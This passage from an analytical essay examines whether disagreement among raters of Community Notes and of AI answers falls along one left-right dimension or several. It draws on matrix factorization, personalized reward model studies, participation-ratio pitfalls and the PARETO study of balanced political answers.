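The designers decided to use only one line, and the ratings determine where each rater and note falls on it. Wojcik and colleagues kept a single factor to avoid overfitting, since they had only 124,241 usable ratings from 3,261 people. They reported that more factors added little and made the results harder to interpret and replicate, but they expected to add some as the number of contributors grew. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), who fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings in *Two Fault Lines*, report that the same reason for using one factor still appeared in X's documentation in 2026.

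Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, also keep one factor in their main model. One of their reasons is that a single dimension explains most roll-call voting in Congress. This assumes that what holds for legislators also holds for raters, which is the point in dispute. They also note that a typical rater scores fewer than 1 percent of all notes, so extra factors may fit noise. But when they tried two factors as a check, errors on held-out ratings fell.

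The three studies can be compared by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings.

| Data | Ratings used | One factor | Two factors | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 pilot in the US | 0.12 million | 0.076 | 0.073 | 4% |
| May–October 2024 | 45 million | 0.082 | 0.071 | 13% |
| Public release of July 2026 | 56 million | 0.095 | 0.084 | 12% |

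Wojcik and colleagues label their figures as root mean squared error, but the figures are so close to the later squared errors that the label is probably a mistake. If the label is correct, the reduction in the first row is about 8 percent. The last row gives the squares of the figures that Andreou and Sirivianos report. They also tried a third factor, which reduced the squared error by only another half a percent.

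A second factor clearly improves prediction in the larger datasets. More data may have made it detectable, as the designers expected. But the pilot was limited to the United States and the system later opened to raters worldwide, so some of the disagreement that the second factor captures may be new.

### What the factors measure

The first factor follows left and right closely, though not perfectly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, used the members of parliament that X accounts follow to estimate the accounts' politics, and compared these estimates with the factors of notes on the accounts' posts. In the United States, 95 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 95 percent of those on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

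Members of Congress are an easy case. For American accounts in general, the comparison gave an AUC of 0.82, which means that if we pick one note at random from each side of zero, the accounts that wrote the annotated posts will be in the expected left-right order 82 percent of the time. Across 13 countries, the factor followed each country's main political division about equally well. In some, including Japan and Brazil, that division also involved attitudes toward elites and institutions.

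Andreou and Sirivianos interpret their second factor as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it. To check that it is more than noise, they shuffled the ratings at random and fitted two factors. Each factor still accounted for half the variation among notes, but predictions of held-out ratings didn't improve at all. So the fact that a factor accounts for a large share of the variation is not evidence that it reflects a real dimension.

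They also tested whether the second factor describes the raters or only reflects the topics of the notes. They estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine. The first dimension reduced the typical error on COVID notes by 0.049, and the second reduced it by a further 0.064. For Ukraine, the reductions were 0.031 and 0.070. So the second kind of disagreement among raters persists from one topic to another.

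The subject of that disagreement is less certain. The second dimension in this test correlated only weakly (0.26) with the supposed trust factor. Raters' positions on the trust factor also differ somewhat between X's regional and language groups, which suggests that the factor may partly reflect where raters live.

### The same raters divide differently by topic

If subject matter affects the number of dimensions, the same raters should line up differently on different topics. Andreou and Sirivianos found that they do. On a map whose horizontal axis is the left-right factor, notes about immigration, elections and guns spread out almost exactly along that axis. Notes about Ukraine spread out at 43 degrees to it, and notes about Israel and Gaza at 49 degrees.

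Disagreement about Ukraine might look nearly one-dimensional on its own, because a single dimension can describe a slanted line. But the line for immigration runs in a different direction, so a model of both topics needs two dimensions. These results cover only the one-fifth of notes that could be assigned to a topic using a list of mostly English keywords.

The comparison with films supports the same conclusion. The table below shows how much data each study had and when extra dimensions stopped helping. The Community Notes figures are from the July 2026 release.

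| Data | Choices per person | Choices per item | Useful dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate votes, 2005–2007 | about 620 | about 100 | 1, perhaps up to 3 |
| 2012 American National Election Study | about 25 | about 1,850 | 1 |
| Community Notes | about 105 | about 78 | 2, with a tiny gain from a third |
| Netflix films | about 209 | about 5,650 | 40 in the plain version, still improving at 300 in the Bayesian one |

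The number of choices per person can't explain the whole pattern, since senators cast three times as many votes per person as Netflix customers gave ratings. But each film had about 70 times as many ratings as each note, which makes dimensions with small effects much easier to find. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of subject matter, a researcher could delete Netflix ratings at random until films had as few ratings as notes, and see how many dimensions still improved predictions.

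No party whips direct how people rate films on Netflix or notes on X. But the main division among Community Notes raters resembles the one in Congress, while film ratings have many more dimensions than either Community Notes ratings or congressional votes. This suggests that the number of dimensions depends more on what people are judging than on whether a party directs them. Parties may still matter, since voters get party cues about immigration but not about films.

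Community Notes may also exaggerate the left-right division. Its contributors volunteer, choose which notes to rate, and know that their ratings help decide what X displays. Wojcik and colleagues cite research suggesting that contributors tend to rate content from the other political side. Just 1 percent of raters supplied 23 percent of the ratings that Andreou and Sirivianos used. People paid by a company to compare answers it assigns them have less opportunity to promote one side.

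### Which AI answers resemble films, and which resemble notes

Stories, poems, gift ideas and dinner plans resemble films in that people can disagree about them in many unrelated ways, such as how much humor or detail they like. A single line would probably miss most of this disagreement, and there would be no meaningful median rater. Personalized reward models, which predict each user's preferences separately, could help most here, but they would need many judgments from each person to detect the smaller differences.

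Answers about immigration, gun laws or election fraud resemble political Community Notes, and people's ratings of them will probably divide along a left-right dimension. Developers should expect at least one more dimension in ratings of answers about vaccines or war reporting. All these answers also vary in length, tone and format, so some of the disagreement will still resemble disagreement about films.

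Other answers resemble notes about scams, which raters of different politics tend to judge alike. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 39 percent of American notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached helpful status, compared with 6 percent of those about presidential candidates and parties. Raters probably also agree about working code and correct arithmetic. If raters agree about what a good answer is, a developer needs only a quality score and can ignore the raters' positions on any line.

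A one-factor model can hide who likes an answer when ratings depend on two factors. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 72 percent of those that were also near the center of the second factor, but only 12 percent of those furthest from that center. Adding a second factor would not by itself have changed this, because the notes furthest out had low intercepts in both versions of the model. But these notes just look mediocre in the one-factor version, while the two-factor version shows that raters at one end of the second factor find them helpful.

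A developer who learned this about an AI answer would still have to decide what to do. Requiring support from both sides of both lines would be stricter than the current Community Notes rule, and accepting support across either line would be more permissive.

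## Ratings of everyday AI answers: how they are collected and how raters differ

Contributors to Community Notes choose which notes to rate. People who compare AI answers are usually paid to do so, and whoever pays them decides who qualifies, which answers they see and sometimes what counts as a good answer. These controls mostly remove disagreement from the ratings, whereas parties and leaders in Congress organize disagreement along a single dimension.

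### Hiring and instructing raters

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, it hired about 40 contractors and screened them partly on how well their judgments matched those of its researchers. Anthropic's public HH ("helpful" and "harmless") dataset had 115 raters, but 28 of them made most of the comparisons (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025).

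Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, collected a larger dataset called Community Alignment. They hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labeling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. The raters completed training and attention tests, and auditors read the raters' reasons for their choices.

Raters had much more freedom in PRISM, a dataset from late 2023. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate answers from 21 language models, and gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They also complain that other feedback datasets rarely document how their makers define good answers, so it is hard to know how much freedom most commercial raters have.

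Instructions resemble party discipline in that a rater may have to mark an answer as better even if she prefers the other, and she may lose work if she refuses. But the two parties in a legislature push their members in opposite directions, while a guideline pushes every rater toward the same answer. In the formula for votes, the guideline adds the same amount to α for every rater.

Suppose raters at γ = −1 and γ = 1 compare two answers, with α = 0 and β = 1. They choose answer 1 with probabilities of 0.16 and 0.84. If a guideline that favors answer 1 adds 2 to α, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.999, so the raters usually agree even though their γ values haven't changed. If party whips instead pushed each rater 1 unit further from zero, the probabilities would be 0.02 and 0.98, and the raters would disagree more often than they did without whips.

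Screening raters is closer to what Nebraska's parties did when they recruited reliable candidates, except that a single developer does the selecting. A developer that keeps only the raters who agree with its researchers narrows the range of views in the pool. If the researchers have similar views on some question, the dimension that divides the public on it may hardly show up in the ratings.

### Who sets the agenda

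In PRISM, raters wrote every prompt themselves, but the researchers influenced the topics by asking each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Abortion, gender identity and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict came up mainly in the controversial conversations, and recipes, travel and popular culture in the open ones. A study's instructions can therefore determine how often raters judge political answers. Community Alignment mixed preset prompts with ones that raters wrote.

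The choice of answers is a stronger form of agenda control. In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, up to four models answered. The highest-scoring model then supplied both answers in every later turn. Kirk and colleagues found that these later pairs were more alike in style and content and that raters gave them closer scores.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues measured how alike such answers are. They had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times, then compared the answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Using several models added only a little variety, since answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked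 for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver.

A rater's choice between two answers gives no information about where the rater stands on a dimension if both answers are at the same point on it. In the model of votes, β is proportional to the distance between the two outcomes, so β = 0 for such a pair. If one pair of answers is a tenth as far apart as another, its β is a tenth as large, and a developer needs roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to locate a rater equally well.

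Zhang and colleagues showed that this happens with differences in values. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in a worldwide survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression. When someone writes to a chatbot about a loss, for instance, a traditional answer might mention the comfort of faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. When they drew sets of four answers from one model in the usual way, only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30 percent included one that stressed security. When they asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

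They then tested whether a model could learn a preference from such data. An AI judge labeled PRISM's original answers, always favoring the same value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on its choices beat their original versions on that value only about half the time. When the judge labeled the more varied answers instead, the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The judge was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the answers.

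A model that keeps giving similar answers limits what raters can choose between, much as a committee limits what legislators can vote on by keeping bills from the floor. But the effect on the record differs. Leaders in Congress have reasons to hold back questions that would split their own party, so the recorded votes still show the division between the parties. Similar answers remove differences in values without anyone intending it. Raters then choose based on small differences in style, and their choices may show no clear dimension at all.

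### Value documents and AI judges

Some developers also write long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These bundle issues much as a party platform does. Someone who could only approve or reject the whole document could not show which parts they disliked.

PRISM asked people about each quality of an answer separately, so its results suggest what bundling would hide. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance ratings of 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They gave an AI's reflection of their values an average importance rating of 54, with a standard deviation of 26. A document that promised both factual answers and answers that fit the user's values would combine a point nearly everyone agrees on with one that divides people.

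Raters who compare two answers don't have to accept or reject a whole document, so this kind of bundling doesn't directly affect their choices. It matters more when a developer replaces raters with an AI judge that applies the document to score answers, and no individual's views enter the comparison.

AI judges also seem to share a standard that differs from people's. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people scored each answer. On whether the language of an answer was acceptable, two AI judges' scores correlated at 0.356 on average, about the same as two people's (0.357), but an AI judge's scores correlated with a person's at only 0.207. Averaging more judges brought the scores closer to people's at first, but Mukherjee and colleagues estimate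 that even an unlimited number of such judges would match the human standard less well than another person does. On whether an answer met the requirements of the task, which is easier to check, the correlation was 0.418 between a judge and a person and 0.474 between two people.

### Features of answers, differences between people, and noise

A developer who wants to keep raters' differences can give each rater a separate set of weights. The simplest personalized reward models calculate a rater's liking for an answer as

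u = w · φ(answer) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ (phi) is a feature of the answer, such as its length or warmth, and each w is how much the rater cares about that feature. As in an ordinary reward model, the probability that the rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores.

People can differ along fewer dimensions than the number of features they judge. Suppose three raters judge answers by brevity, warmth and political slant, with these weights.

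| Rater | Brevity | Warmth | Slant to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The model needs three features to predict the raters' choices, but the raters differ along only one dimension. This would still be true if C also cared more about warmth than B did, and A cared less by the same amount. The two weights would rise together from A to B to C, so one number per rater would still describe the differences.

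Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict the weight a person gives each feature from facts about the person, such as age and education. They use a table of numbers with a row for each fact and a column for each feature. The rank of the table limits how many dimensions people can differ on, however many features there are. With 20 facts and 4,096 features, a full table has 81,920 numbers, while a table of rank 2 can be built from 2 × (20 + 4,096) = 8,232. Lee and colleagues assume that the rank is low, but they don't show that people differ in so few ways.

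Another method studies how answers differ, though it can look like a study of how people differ. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about 550,000 comparisons and subtracted the embedding of each rejected answer from that of the chosen one. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most. Each direction can serve as a separate scoring rule, and some have a recognizable meaning. In a small test with one model, the best of the top 100 directions picked the funnier answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for an ordinary reward model.

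The analysis pools all the comparisons, including some made by a language model, regardless of who made them. It would return thousands of directions even if one person had made every choice. Luo and colleagues therefore found many ways in which answers differ, and their method can combine them to fit a new user. The number of directions doesn't indicate how many dimensions divide people.

Raters can also disagree without having different tastes. In the model that Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use, everyone shares the same score r for each answer, but some people follow it more consistently:

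P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(s(r₁ − r₂))

The parameter s measures a rater's consistency. If answer 1 is better by 2 points, a careful rater with s = 1 chooses it 88 percent of the time, and a careless one with s = 0.25 does so 62 percent of the time. The two will disagree on about 41 percent of such pairs, although they would rank the answers identically if they made no mistakes. The careless rater needs clearer questions or more time, and personalization would not help.

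### Do more features improve prediction?

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, 2025) tested the weighted-feature model on simulated raters so they could control how much the raters disagreed. They defined 13 features, such as an answer's length and its number of adverbs, and each rater either liked or disliked each one. The model had to learn its own features from the raters' comparisons.

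As the population became more divided, the model's predictions for new raters hardly got worse if it learned 32 or more features, but did get worse if it learned fewer. So the model did best with more than twice as many learned features as the 13 that determined the choices, which is another reason not to treat the number of features as a number of dimensions. About 30 comparisons were enough to adapt the model to a new rater. With 10, it predicted about 70 percent of the rater's choices correctly.

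They also trained a model that didn't distinguish between raters, then adapted only its final weights to each new person. This worked no better than not adapting it at all. The result is important for the evidence from real people because a model that learns from pooled ratings may never develop the features that would separate one rater from another.

Barreto and colleagues also ran a test that used existing reward models as raters. Their model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but the test included only pairs of answers on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority. Selecting pairs this way is reasonable for testing a method for handling disagreement, but it means the test can't measure how common disagreement is.

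*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question because it uses choices by real people. The researchers split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part, then checked whether removing the personal part made predictions on held-out data worse. For Community Alignment, they used data from 200 people who had compared answers in English, with a median of 225 pairs per person.

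| Choices | Existing reward model | Shared weights only | Shared and personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 64% | 67% | 67% |
| Simulated raters with opposing tastes | 48% | 52% | 91% |

The shared weights improved predictions by three points, and the personal weights added nothing. Accuracy stayed the same whether the model let people differ in 1, 5, 8, 10 or 20 directions. Personal weights didn't help for the people with the most data or for new people whose weights the model learned from up to 50 pairs. On PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their choices about as well as someone else's did.

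At least one of the earlier, more positive results was wrong. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the released code for LoRe, an earlier personalized reward model. The code formatted chosen answers as plain text but rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so the punctuation revealed which answer the rater had chosen. When they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 percent.

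How strong would a personal dimension have to be for this test to find it? Suppose one accounted for 14 percent of the variation in people's choices, as ideology did in the survey of political opinion by Lauderdale and colleagues. With about 135 training pairs per person (60 percent of 225), the model could estimate most people's positions well, and accuracy should rise from 67 to about 72 percent. The test would easily have detected that. A dimension that accounted for 2 percent would add only about half a point, which is close to the limit of what the test could detect. (These calculations assume normal curves and a model that already knows how each answer relates to the dimension.)

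So Community Alignment probably doesn't contain one strong dimension of personal difference that this model could use. But the model's features came from an existing reward model trained on pooled preferences, the kind that Barreto and colleagues could not adapt to individuals. Eldagla and colleagues did show that their method recovers personal tastes when these are present. When they added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. But they placed the artificial tastes directly in the reward model's embeddings, so this check doesn't show whether the embeddings leave out differences that matter to real people. They say that weaker preferences, or ones the embeddings represent differently, could still exist.

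Training a larger model on pooled ratings may not predict people's choices much better. In *PEBS* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on PRISM correctly predicted 64 percent of choices by people whose ratings it was not trained on, about three percentage points more than a much smaller model. Its errors on the other 36 percent could come from personal taste, careless choices or pairs of answers so alike that nobody has a real preference.

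Tests designed around personal tastes show that individual preferences are hard to predict even when they clearly differ. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76 percent in every subject area. Models given no information about the user still did better than chance, probably because what one person wants partly overlaps with what nearly everyone wants.

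The number of raters also limits what a developer can learn. Barreto and colleagues derived an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in the population it is meant to serve. When there are many raters, the limit is roughly proportional to

√((W/n + B) ÷ m)

where m is the number of raters and n the number of comparisons each one makes. W is how much the error varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, and B is how much it varies between people. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first term. Suppose W is 0.20, B is 0.05 and the budget is 10,000 comparisons. With 100 raters making 100 comparisons each, the formula gives 0.023, but with 10,000 raters making one each, it gives 0.005. A dataset that relies mostly on 28 people does badly by this measure. But one comparison per person is far too little to estimate anyone's personal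 weights, so a developer who wants to study differences needs many raters and many comparisons from each.

### Counting dimensions when raters make mistakes

Some researchers skip prediction and estimate the number of dimensions directly from the eigenvalues λ of the ratings, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ²

If all the variation lies along one line, the ratio is 1, and if it divides equally among three lines, the ratio is 3. In the earlier example of bundled bills, separate votes on two issues gave eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the ratio is 16 ÷ 8 = 2.0. Votes on the packages gave 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the ratio is 16 ÷ 7, or about 2.3. The packages had a higher ratio, although their votes had only one underlying line, because coin flips made up the rest of the variation, and noise can raise the ratio just as extra dimensions would.

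This gets worse as the number of raters grows. Suppose all raters share one standard but make independent mistakes, so that every pair of raters correlates at r. With R raters, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (R − 1)r and the others are all 1 − r, which gives

participation ratio = R ÷ (1 + (R − 1)r²)

If r is 0.3, the ratio is 2.5 for 3 raters, 7.9 for 25 and 10.1 for 100. Someone who read the ratio as the number of dimensions would report about ten for the group of 100, even though it has only one.

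The ratio also can't exceed the number of raters. Mukherjee and colleagues had three people rate each answer, so their ratio could be at most 3. They say it doesn't measure how many dimensions human judgment has. They found ratios of about 2.1 for whether an answer met the task's requirements and about 2.4 for the two questions that were more subjective, on acceptable language and made-up content. They use this difference to predict which kinds of questions AI judges are likely to get wrong.

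If raters shared one standard and their scores were noisier on some questions than on others, the ratios would be almost exactly the same. Two people's scores correlated at 0.474 on the task question, and the formula for three raters turns that into a ratio of 2.07. On the subjective questions they correlated at 0.357 and 0.364, which gives 2.39 and 2.37. The ratios therefore add little to the finding that people agree less on subjective questions, and they are not evidence that people judge those questions along more dimensions.

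The participation ratio also does not measure how much people disagree. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, each rater's 13 likes and dislikes were independent, so the participation ratio of the differences between raters' weights was 13. It would still be 13 if 99 percent of raters liked each feature and so hardly disagreed. A researcher should compare the ratio with what one dimension plus the observed noise would produce, and check whether extra dimensions improve held-out prediction.

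### Who disagrees, and about what

Raters often disagree about everyday AI answers, as Jiang and colleagues found when they had 25 people judge each pair of answers to open-ended requests. Existing reward models matched people's ratings less well where opinions were divided, even if the two answers were of similar overall quality. But 25 judgments of one pair can't show whether the minority had different tastes or chose carelessly.

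In PRISM, people with different backgrounds sometimes asked nearly the same question. In one group of prompts, seven religious and seven nonreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people still preferred different answers when the question was the same, so the disagreement doesn't come only from asking about different things.

People's backgrounds had some influence on what they asked about, though most topics drew a wide mix of people. Women and nonbinary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested links between identity and topic, and found that about 11 percent were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1 percent.

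The ranking of models also changed with the group of raters. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among American participants, a Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that the order of the top ten models varied a great deal between random samples of 100 people. Rankings changed with the topic too. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in open-ended ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

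Among a representative sample of Americans, the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45 percent of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Length, formatting and refusals to answer all affected the scores, but together they explained only 6 percent of the variation. In Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that always guessing that raters preferred the longer answer would be right only 51 percent of the time. The most obvious features of style therefore leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

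Zhang and colleagues looked for differences in values more directly. Besides collecting Community Alignment, they surveyed 15,000 people, chosen to be representative of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, from travel tips to wedding toasts, and picked one of four answers. For most prompts, three of the answers represented the two ends and the middle of one Inglehart–Welzel dimension. The main analysis left out the fourth, an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

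In every country, people's average positions formed a single cluster around the middle but spread into all four corners of the map. People within a country differed greatly, and the two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries. So the survey doesn't suggest a population split into two distant camps, the pattern that made the simulated legislatures look one-dimensional.

But random choice could account for part of the spread. If the prompts were divided about equally between the two dimensions, each person's position on a dimension is an average of at most about seven choices. For someone who picked at random among the three answers, that average would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a population with no values at all would also spread into all four corners. A stronger test would check whether people who chose traditional answers to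 half of the prompts did so again on the other half. The survey also can't show how many dimensions people have, because the researchers picked the dimensions in advance and had a Llama model write answers that varied along them.

Neither dataset shows whether politics predicts these choices, so a left-right division could exist in some of these ratings without anyone having noticed it. PRISM recorded participants' age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity and country, but its background questions didn't cover party or political views. Zhang and colleagues note that the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions correlate with common political divides, but their main analysis places people by the answers they chose and doesn't compare those choices with how people vote.

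Two additions to the usual procedure would help. Asking raters which party they support would let researchers run the within-group test that Aldrich and colleagues used on senators. Showing raters some of the same pairs again a few weeks later would separate lasting differences in taste from careless choices. Neither a better reward model nor a larger pool of raters can do this on its own.

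## Experiments on AI answers to contested political questions

If raters divide from left to right on any answers, it should be on those about abortion, guns and immigration. Community Alignment has no political prompts and PRISM didn't record people's positions on issues, so neither can test this directly. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected a dataset, PARETO, that can be used to test it. They found that people on opposite sides of an issue often approve of the same answer.

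### How PARETO works

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree mainly about values, and used one survey question per issue to define two sides. On guns, one side wants the government to impose stricter controls, and the other wants it to protect broad Second Amendment rights. The researchers took ten prompts per issue from Reddit posts and lightly edited them. They made sure to include neutral prompts and prompts strongly worded in each direction. In one strongly worded prompt, the writer asks whether immigration officers can arrest a neighbor who slammed a door while speaking Spanish.

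Each prompt got eight answers of up to about 150 words. GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama each wrote a default answer with minimal instructions. GPT also wrote three more answers, one arguing for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and closed with the trade-offs. This made 20 × 10 × 8 = 1,600 answers.

The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each judged answers on four randomly chosen issues. For each issue, they stated their own position, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and said how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response." This produced 208,152 ratings, but they come from only 29,736 readings of an answer, or about 19 per answer. That is too few for a reliable score on any single answer, though averages over many answers are reliable.

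The table shows average approval across the 20 issues. A score of 0.5 means people neither agreed nor disagreed that they approved, and 0.75 means they agreed. A person's side depends on their position on each issue, so a Republican who wants a $15 minimum wage counts as liberal on that issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
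| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The earlier formula q + wf, where q is an answer's quality and f is its slant, describes these results well. If w is 1 for the conservative side and −1 for the liberal side, GPT's conservative answers have a quality of 0.61 and a slant of 0.13. Its balanced answers have a quality of about 0.68 and almost no slant. Grok's default answers also have almost no slant, but their quality is only about 0.60, so both sides like them less than GPT's balanced answers.

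Grok's slant is close to zero only on average. The liberal side liked its answers more than the conservative side did on abortion and affirmative action, but less on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Opposite slants cancel out in an average, so a model can look moderate, as can a survey respondent with strong liberal views on some issues and strong conservative views on others.

### Agreeing on an answer while disagreeing on the issue

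The two sides would by definition split in a vote on gun control, but they gave nearly the same scores when they rated balanced answers. A rater's choice between two balanced answers shows almost nothing about their position, and the same is true of the near-identical answers that models often give. Raters choosing between a conservative and a liberal answer would probably split by side. So how one-dimensional the political ratings look depends heavily on which answers the developer asks people to compare.

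When people read a balanced answer instead of one that argued for their own side, their agreement that the answer "is fair" fell by at most 2 percent on average. This weakens the original argument's assumption that raters use the same judgments they would use to vote. Someone can want abortion to be illegal and still think that a good answer explains both positions.

The averages don't show how much people on the same side differ. Suppose the two sides are equally large and scores within each have a standard deviation of 0.3. A person's side would then account for about 16 percent of the variation in approval of GPT's one-sided answers, about 4 percent for its default answers, and almost none for its balanced ones. So even on these issues, most of the disagreement between individuals could be unrelated to which side they are on.

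Some features of the design probably made the sides look further apart than they would in ordinary use. Participants stated their position just before reading each answer, which may have led them to judge it as supporters or opponents. The researchers also told GPT to present the one-sided arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters. Gentler arguments might have lost less approval from the other side.

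The drop in approval also varied by issue. When people read a balanced answer instead of one for their side, approval fell by an average of less than 10 percent among both liberals and conservatives. But it fell by 26 percent among conservatives on abortion, and by 14 percent among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute the large drops to people who disapprove of including the other side at all. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers, writing, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

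Some people see explaining both positions as a concession to the wrong one, so their disagreement over the issue extends to the answer. They seem to be a minority. Participants strongly disliked 4 percent of the balanced answers they read, compared with 14 percent of the one-sided ones. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, though that is only modest approval.

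### Why a median rule would choose the one-sided answer

Raters who agreed with a one-sided answer scored balanced answers about 0.06 lower than the one-sided answer, while raters on the other side scored balanced answers about 0.21 higher. A one-sided answer therefore gets higher average approval only if at least 78 percent of raters are on its side.

A median rule can select an answer with lower average approval than an alternative. Suppose each rater's ranking matched their side's averages. Conservatives would rank the conservative answer first, the balanced one second and the liberal one last, and liberals would rank them in the opposite order. These preferences are single-peaked, with the balanced answer in the middle. But in a pool of 51 conservatives and 50 liberals, the median rater is a conservative, so the conservative answer wins. Its average approval would be 0.61, compared with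 0.68 for the balanced answer.

One dimension and single-peaked preferences are therefore not enough for the median rule to produce a compromise. There must also be raters near the middle who prefer a compromise, and a two-sided survey question can't show how many there are. PARETO can't show how individuals rank the answers, because each person read only one answer per issue.

Stray and colleagues propose a different rule. They first discard any answer if one side prefers an alternative that the other side likes at least as much. Of the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Balanced answers won under this rule on 60 percent of the issues, and no other kind won on more than 15 percent. The rule doesn't need one left-right line for all issues, since the sides can differ from issue to issue.

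### What the dimensional analysis measured

In PARETO, Stray and colleagues applied principal component analysis to participants' positions on the issues, but not to their ratings of answers. The first component ran from liberal to conservative, but several issues did not align closely with it. Labor unions and the death penalty were each more than 45 degrees away from it. The second component accounted for almost as much variation as the first.

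These results concern public opinion, as Marble and Tyler's do, and don't show how people differ when they rate AI answers. They are also weak evidence of a second dimension, because each person gave positions on only four of the 20 issues, so only about 235 people answered any given pair of questions.

Empty cells can make the first dimension look much weaker than it is. Suppose there is only one shared dimension and every pair of issues correlates at 0.3. With complete data, the first eigenvalue would be 6.7 and each of the others 0.7. Analysts commonly fill each empty cell with the average position on that issue. Because only 3 in 19 of the people who answered one question also answered any particular other one, this would shrink the correlations to 0.3 × 3/19, or about 0.05. The first eigenvalue would fall to 1.9 and the others would rise to 0.95. The first component would then have only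 twice the variance of the second, instead of nearly ten times, even though opinion hadn't changed. The second component would be mostly noise, and chance would partly determine which issues seemed to lie along it.

Most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative positions, but this is also compatible with a strong shared dimension. For example, someone who takes the liberal side 80 percent of the time will give a mixed set of four answers 59 percent of the time. Once the researchers had coded each position as liberal or conservative, positions on every pair of issues correlated positively, which would be unlikely if people's positions were unrelated.

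Ratings of the seven statements were strongly correlated, so people who approved of an answer also tended to call it fair and say they would use the AI again. This suggests that the statements mostly measure one overall judgment of an answer, but it doesn't show that people differ from each other along a single dimension.

The released data could still test whether a general left-right leaning affects ratings. Two people might both favor stricter gun control, while one is liberal and the other conservative on the other three issues. If a general leaning matters, the more liberal person should rate a liberal answer about guns higher, whereas the two should rate it similarly if only their views on guns matter. A researcher could predict each rating from the answer's quality and slant, how generously the person rates in general, and the person's position on that issue, then check whether adding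 their positions on the other issues improves predictions of held-out ratings.

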